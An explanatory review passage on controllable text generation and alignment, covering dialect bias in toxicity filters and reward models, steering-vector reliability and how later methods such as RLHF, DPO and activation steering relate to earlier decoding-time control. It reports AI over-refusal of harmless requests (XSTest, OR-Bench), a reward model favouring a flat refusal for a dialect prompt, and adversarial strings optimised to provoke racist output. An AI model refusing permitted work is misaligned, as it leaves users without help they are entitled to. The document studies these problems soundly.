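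This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. They trained their models on website comments and tested them on tweets, which probably explains part of the rise in perplexity for both dialects. If the comments contained little African-American English, tweets in that dialect were also further from the training data, and the gap could have widened even with perfect labels. Some of the threefold gap in unmodified GPT-2 may also come from the rewriting, since a rewritten tweet is probably tidier and easier to predict than the original.

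Still, Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss for African-American English when they filtered training data with a different classifier, so the problem isn't specific to one method or one set of labels.

### Dialect in reward models

A reward model also learns from people's judgements, so it could pick up the same bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for this bias. The paper cites Xu and colleagues, and Maarten Sap co-wrote both papers.

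One study used grammar and spelling rules to translate 1,843 prompts from a public benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, into African-American English. All 17 reward models tested picked the better answer less often after the translation. The rate fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

Some of the errors affected safety. One reward model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

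Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the two versions of each answer. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. They also scored mainstream replies higher when the user had written in African-American English. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to answer such users in mainstream English. Whether this harms them depends on what they want. In one study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that didn't.

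The result was much less clear for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs from social media and transcribed speech, six reward models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African-American English and two had no significant preference. The translation rules may partly explain the difference. Speakers of the dialect had rated text produced with the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising odd text to some extent. But the second test also had a weakness, because it gave the reward models texts without a prompt, which is not how they are normally used.

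Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found no consistent preference for either dialect. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream and African-American English, with the same correct answer following both versions of each problem. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but the differences were small and depended on the task. On average, the models favoured mainstream English for algorithm problems and African-American English for logic and planning. In one family, a reward model built on the base model favoured mainstream English, while the version built on the instruction-tuned model favoured African-American English.

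Yang also used the reward models to score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in dialect text, such as "wanna", scored higher than tokens found only in mainstream text, such as "Calculate". This may not reflect dialect, since "Calculate" would be a strange answer from anyone. But it suggests that these reward models don't simply penalise a list of dialect words, so removing such words from their training data probably wouldn't fix the bias.

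### Refusing harmless requests

In another example from Mire and colleagues, the error went the other way. For a question about where to euthanize a sick dog, a reward model gave the higher score to a sympathetic answer in mainstream English but to a flat refusal in African-American English.

Chat models have often refused harmless requests because of an alarming word. Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023) to measure this, using 250 safe questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat fully refused 38% of them with Meta's default system prompt, which contained long safety instructions, and 14% without it. Meta stopped recommending the prompt in August 2023, after users complained about false refusals.

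*OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui and colleagues, extended the test to 80,000 machine-written prompts. Models that refused toxic requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. One would expect this pattern if developers had made models safer partly by making them more likely to refuse prompts containing certain words.

Developers have since tried to teach models to tell which prompts are actually harmful. *FalseReject* (2025) provides 16,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, with good answers, and models fine-tuned on it refused fewer such prompts without becoming less safe. OpenAI had earlier trained models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. For GPT-5, it instead rewarded the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, so a word like "kill" in the question should matter less.

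Safety classifiers have improved too. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, and their successor refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

### Prompts that pull the other way

Control is also harder when the prompt leads away from the desired attribute. Liu and colleagues tested this for DExperts with 2,500 prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative. The table shows how often each system produced positive text on these prompts and on neutral ones.

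| System | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.8 |
| GPT-2 trained further on positive web text | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.5 |
| PPLM* | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |

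\* On a tenth of the prompts.

The positive expert was the most successful at continuing negative prompts positively, but mainly because its continuations had little to do with the prompts. It was trained on film reviews and tended to turn every text into one, as its high perplexity suggests. DExperts clearly did best among the systems that stayed closer to the prompt. Subtracting a negative anti-expert without adding a positive expert hardly worked, because text can be less negative without being positive.

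The lowest scores may partly be luck. GPT-2's score is 0% only because Liu and colleagues chose prompts for which all 25 of its continuations were negative. A prompt that leads to positive text 4% of the time still has a 36% chance of meeting that standard. Fresh samples from plain GPT-2 would probably have included some positive ones, so PPLM's real effect may be smaller than 8.7 percentage points.

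Steering toward negative text was easier than steering toward positive text. On prompts that GPT-2 had almost always continued positively, DExperts produced negative text 64% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse.

### Hostile prefixes

PPLM did much better against the strings optimised to provoke racist output. Dathathri and colleagues generated 50 texts from each of ten such strings, and four volunteers labelled them. PPLM cut the number of toxic texts from 318 (63.6%) to 23 (4.6%). The improvement was large for every string, and chance can't explain it.

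But the test was small and narrow. The strings were optimised against unmodified GPT-2, and such strings are often fragile, so almost any change to the model's hidden states might have weakened them. A harder test would use strings optimised against GPT-2 and PPLM together. PPLM made no statistically significant difference on any of the three plain prompts that only named an ethnic or religious group.

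Like Liu and colleagues, Dathathri and colleagues warned that a method able to suppress an attribute can also amplify it.

### Steering vectors that work backwards

Activation steering is hard to rely on for unfamiliar inputs because the same vector can have opposite effects on two similar questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) studied this with contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model.

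For each question, they took the model's logit for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its logit for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. The line slopes upwards if the steering vector works, but for several datasets it sloped downwards on almost half of the questions.

The average difference can rise even when steering lowers the difference on many questions. If steering raises it by 2 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40, the average rises by 0.8. Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced the method, had reported averages.

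Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that "A" and "B" marked the wanted answer equally often, as did "Yes" and "No". Even so, a vector often worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter or word, and which letter worked better differed between datasets. See and colleagues' 2019 chatbot had a similar problem because its control for asking questions acted on question words.

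In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states to find out why steering is unreliable. Across 36 datasets, steering the smallest Llama 2 chat model moved about a third of answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Braun and colleagues found that a steering vector works better when the differences it averages point in similar directions. Suppose three questions have the differences (4, 0), (4, 1) and (−2, 2). Their average is (2, 1), which is close in direction to the first two but points partly away from the third. Adding it to the hidden states for the third question will therefore probably weaken the behaviour. Developers can calculate this agreement with little compute before they use a vector, and low agreement is a warning sign.

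Counting the answers that steering shifted in the wrong direction makes it look somewhat worse than it is, because a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions and models from 2023 and early 2024, so the shares may differ for open-ended answers from current models.

Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well without the instructions mostly still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effects were consistently smaller, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the instructions had changed the model's behaviour a lot, though the correlation was weak. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't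 already do.

### Is training the weights more robust?

Neither changing the weights nor steering at decoding time was consistently better in the GPT-2 experiments. In Xu and colleagues' test, further training on non-toxic text preserved fluency better than PPLM or GeDi but had the same dialect bias. On Liu and colleagues' negative prompts, further training did better than PPLM but worse than GeDi and DExperts. In both cases, the data and the quality of the scorer seem to have mattered more than whether the weights changed.

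Preference fine-tuning is a stronger form of training than either of these. When developers find that a model refuses harmless questions, they can add such questions to the training data, and the model can learn to tell a dangerous request from an innocent one that uses the same words. A word list can't make that distinction, and the small classifiers of 2019 mostly couldn't either. For requests that contain alarming words, training the behavior into the weights is probably now the more robust approach.

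There is less evidence of progress on dialect. Yang found that current models, including GPT-5.5, still reason less well about problems written in African-American English. In nine smaller models, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. The gap begins before alignment training. Yang's base models had about 1.75 times the perplexity on the African-American English versions of the problems. Reward models with small and inconsistent preferences are unlikely to correct that.

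Intervening during generation may even be more robust to deliberate attacks. Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Zou and colleagues in which steering withstood attacks that broke models aligned by prompting or fine-tuning. But a steering vector is hard to rely on if it moves a third of ordinary answers in the wrong direction, even if it withstands attacks.

If a toxicity classifier used at decoding time turns out to penalise a dialect, the developer can replace it without retraining the language model. A reward model with the same fault affects the language model's weights during training, so the developer has to train the language model again to remove the effects.

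## Which later methods drew on the earlier work

Researchers' statements about their sources, and the careers of people who worked on both earlier and later methods, are better evidence of influence than a shared formula or a shared mistake. A later method may resemble an earlier one because its developers modified the earlier one (direct descent), because they reached something similar on their own (parallel invention), or because both methods have a common ancestor.

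### What the later papers cite

The table shows which of four decoding-time methods the papers behind six later methods cite.

| Later method | PPLM | GeDi | FUDGE | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DPO (2023) | No | No | No | No |
| Activation addition (2023) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Controlled decoding (2024) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARGS (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
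| Proxy-tuning (2024) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three methods change how a program chooses the next token or block of tokens, and they account for nine of the 13 citations. What researchers wrote about each method is more informative than the count, because they sometimes cite a paper out of courtesy and may have read papers that they don't cite.

Proxy-tuning is the clearest example of a later method that drew directly on the earlier work. Three of the seven DExperts authors, Alisa Liu, Noah Smith and Yejin Choi, also co-wrote the proxy-tuning paper. Liu and colleagues state that their work builds on DExperts and uses its equation. They add that machine translation researchers had briefly tried combining several models' predictions in 2019, so DExperts had a predecessor too.

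Controlled decoding draws on both FUDGE and reinforcement learning. Mudgal and colleagues made one version, CD-FUDGE, by replacing FUDGE's yes-or-no attribute with a reward. They adapted the other, CD-Q, from a reinforcement learning algorithm previously used to play Atari games. CD-FUDGE trains its scorer of partial text on the reward of the finished text, while CD-Q uses the average of the scorer's own scores one token later. For example, if two next tokens are equally likely and CD-Q's scorer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the target for the text before them is 0.5.

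In the experiment on longer replies, blockwise decoding matched best-of-n with CD-Q but not with CD-FUDGE. CD-FUDGE predicted length much less accurately, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this caused the difference. Both versions substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness.

Khanov and colleagues, who developed ARGS, cite all four methods in one sentence to make the point that this research had not connected decoding to alignment. ARGS uses the weighted decoding rule with a reward as its feature. Since they knew the earlier work, they probably took the rule from it, but they don't say that they took it from any particular method.

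Ouyang and colleagues mention PPLM and GeDi twice in the InstructGPT paper. They first say both steer a model with "a second (usually smaller) language model". This is true of GeDi, but PPLM uses a word list or a small classifier that reads the base model's own hidden states. Later, in a list of open questions, they suggest combining RLHF with control codes or a smaller model that changes sampling. They evidently saw decoding-time control as a possible addition to RLHF rather than its source.

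Mudgal and colleagues later tried such a combination, using blockwise decoding on a model already trained with DPO. With eight candidates per block, the combination gave about the same balance of quality and KL divergence as 32 candidates without DPO. They don't present the experiment as a response to OpenAI's suggestion.

The older research influenced InstructGPT's developers more directly through its warnings. Ouyang and colleagues cite the detoxification studies by Welbl and by Xu to show that well-meant interventions can have side effects, such as making a model worse at predicting text from under-represented groups. However, the two bias benchmarks they used, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, test for stereotypes, not how well a model handles dialect.

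In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues cite none of the four methods. They place their work at the intersection of reinforcement learning for language models and learning from human preferences. For the tilted distribution, they cite four papers, the oldest a 2007 paper on robot control. PPLM's developers started from Bayes' rule and an image generator, so the two groups seem to have arrived at the shared formula independently.

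The one indirect connection is Marc Dymetman, who co-wrote two of those four papers and had earlier worked with Khalifa and Elsahar on the distributional approach to controlled text generation. Rafailov and colleagues therefore did read work from a group that had worked on controllable generation. But the formula was already in the reinforcement learning papers they cite, so they could have found it without that group's work.

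*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* calls PPLM "an early antecedent" because PPLM also changes a model's hidden states without changing its weights. Elsewhere, the paper wrongly lists PPLM among methods that change the weights. It uses FUDGE only for comparison.

The acknowledgement of PPLM may also have come after the invention. This version of the paper includes tests on LLaMA-3, a 2024 model, so it is later than the 2023 original. According to its contribution statement, Gavin Leech reviewed the literature and wrote the main text from an earlier post by other team members. Three of the seven authors had previously worked on understanding and controlling a maze-solving network, which is a more likely source of the idea than PPLM. Activation addition therefore looks like an independent invention whose developers later recognised its similarity to PPLM.

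### People who worked on both

Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented in 2022 in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, is the most visible combination of the two lines of research. Mudgal and colleagues describe its training as a variant of PPO with an extra penalty that involves a language model.

Six of the ten people who wrote DeepMind's detoxification study also worked on Sparrow. They included Amelia Glaese, Sparrow's first author, and Sumanth Dathathri, who was first author on the PPLM paper. The Sparrow team also included Abigail See, who led the 2019 chatbot study with the "What???????" failure, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked with Ziegler on fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences. Sparrow's developers must therefore have known the decoding-time research well, but they still chose to train the weights. We can't tell from the author lists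 how much the earlier experience shaped that choice.

Other researchers also moved from decoding-time control to training a model's weights. Ximing Lu, a co-author of DExperts, led *Quark* (2022), which trains a model with rewards. Kevin Yang, the first author of FUDGE, led *RLCD* (2023), which trains a model with automatically generated preferences. In 2023 Yang also worked on a new decoding-time method, PREADD, with Dan Klein, his co-author on FUDGE.

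The path from controllable generation to later alignment work is clearer in Tomasz Korbak's career, where both author lists and citations document it. With Elsahar, Dymetman and another colleague, Korbak wrote a 2022 paper comparing reinforcement learning with the distributional approach. In the same year, Korbak led the paper on the Bayesian reading of RLHF, and in 2023 co-wrote a long critique of RLHF's limitations. Mudgal and colleagues compare their main theorem with a result from the Bayesian paper and describe their contribution as extending the connection to token-by-token decoding.

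### The older origins of RLHF and representation engineering

RLHF can't have come from PPLM, because Ziegler and colleagues had used it on GPT-2 before PPLM appeared. Ouyang and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on robots and Atari games, as well as uses of human feedback in translation, dialogue and story generation, some from 2016 and 2018. Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL-penalised objective to Jaques and colleagues. The similarity between PPLM and RLHF therefore mostly reflects parallel development, since both groups needed a way to keep an optimised model from producing nonsense.

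Activation steering also has sources outside controllable generation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* cites word2vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from that for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives something close to "queen". The paper also cites image generators in which adding a direction for smiling changes the expression on a face. PPLM drew on image generation too, though on a different method.

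Several groups developed activation steering at about the same time. The activation engineering paper says that inference-time intervention was invented independently and that representation engineering followed its own work. Zou and colleagues, who introduced representation engineering, name cognitive neuroscience as a source of their ideas.

A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, compares representation engineering with probing, mechanistic interpretability and other ways of explaining models. It describes the difference as one of scale, since representation engineering studies activity across a whole population of artificial neurons instead of analyzing the network unit by unit. Representation engineering therefore draws more on interpretability than on PPLM, even though adding something to the hidden states resembles what PPLM does.

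### Why fine-tuning took over

Decoding-time methods use extra compute for every token, while fine-tuning uses it once. If fine-tuning a model takes as much compute as generating ten billion tokens, a control method that doubles the compute per token uses more overall after ten billion tokens. A popular chat service soon generates more than that.

Fine-tuning also suited the requests people made. About 46% of the prompts in one of OpenAI's InstructGPT datasets asked for new text such as stories or advertisements. The rest included questions, brainstorming, chat, rewriting and summaries. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, the user wants an outline of a commercial based on the summary of a Broadway play. A person can judge whether the outline is any good by comparing two attempts, but a sentiment classifier or a list of theatre words can't measure its quality.

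A control method usually needs a new scorer for each attribute, whereas InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in general, so a user who wants a cheerful review can ask for one. It could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained few examples of either. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task.

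Fine-tuning then became easier too. DPO simplified preference training, and other methods reduced the number of parameters developers had to train. This weakened one of the main arguments for leaving the weights unchanged. None of these papers studies why researchers changed direction, so the relative importance of these reasons is uncertain.

### Why decoding-time methods came back

By 2024, some of the best models were available only through their developers' interfaces. Liu and colleagues cite GPT-4's private weights as a reason for proxy-tuning, which needs only a model's predictions. But companies also restricted access to those predictions. GPT-3's interface had returned log-probabilities for 100 tokens at each step, while GPT-3.5's returned five. GPT-3.5's interface also couldn't continue a partly written response, so Liu and colleagues could steer the model only on questions with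 one-token answers. Closed models increased the demand for decoding-time control but also made it harder to use. Liu and colleagues urge developers to share at least their models' output probabilities.

Differences between people's preferences were another reason. Ouyang and colleagues, whose preference data came from about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers, had already noted that no single model can match everyone's preferences. They suggested models that could be adapted to different groups' preferences. Khanov and colleagues make a related argument for ARGS, which can switch to a new reward model immediately, while PPO requires another round of training. They add that this could help small organisations that can't afford such training.

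Slower generation may also have become more acceptable, since best-of-n and reasoning models spend extra computation on each answer. With ARGS, a 2.7-billion-parameter model took only 1.9 times as long per response as with greedy decoding. In a test with a smaller model, ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. This comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage because the same reward model guided ARGS, trained PPO and scored the responses.

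Decoding-time methods have returned mostly to supplement fine-tuning rather than replace it. Controlled decoding worked well when applied to a model trained with DPO, and proxy-tuning requires a small model that is already fine-tuned.

### From attributes to rewards

The same techniques also acquired new names. In 2020, Dymetman's group published *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. In 2023, Dymetman, Korbak and colleagues published *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. The table pairs some of the older terms with the closest later ones.

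| Controllable generation | Alignment research |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Reward or preference |
| Discriminator for unfinished text | Value function |
| Detoxification | Harmlessness or safety |
| Control strength | Size of the KL penalty |

The terms in each pair are not exact synonyms. A response can be harmful without containing a rude word, and whether people prefer it depends on the request. The new terms partly reflect broader aims, but they can also obscure what the later work shares with the earlier work. Someone searching for papers on "alignment" could easily miss FUDGE, for example, and this may explain some of the missing citations.

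The change was gradual. Rafailov and colleagues still cite DPO's "ability to control sentiment of generations" in their abstract. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* tests sentiment and toxicity, two standard tasks of controllable generation, but discusses the results under the heading of value alignment. It also speculates that activation addition changes a model's current mixture of goals and priorities. Tests on film reviews and toxic prompts are weak evidence for this claim, since a model can write more cheerfully without any change in its goals.

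In her 2021 survey *Controllable Neural Text Generation*, Lilian Weng of OpenAI covered PPLM and reinforcement learning from human preferences as approaches to the same problem. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues list Weng first among the OpenAI staff they thank for discussions that helped shape their research. So at least one person close to InstructGPT knew the controllable generation literature well, though the acknowledgement gives no details of the discussions.

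Later surveys classify these methods in different ways. In 2024, Liang and colleagues still used "controllable text generation" as the general term for both training and decoding methods. In 2025, Pan and colleagues placed adding and subtracting logits under "training-free alignment". In 2026, Wang and colleagues grouped methods by their place in decoding. Surveys group methods by similarity, so two methods can share a category even if their developers never read each other's work.
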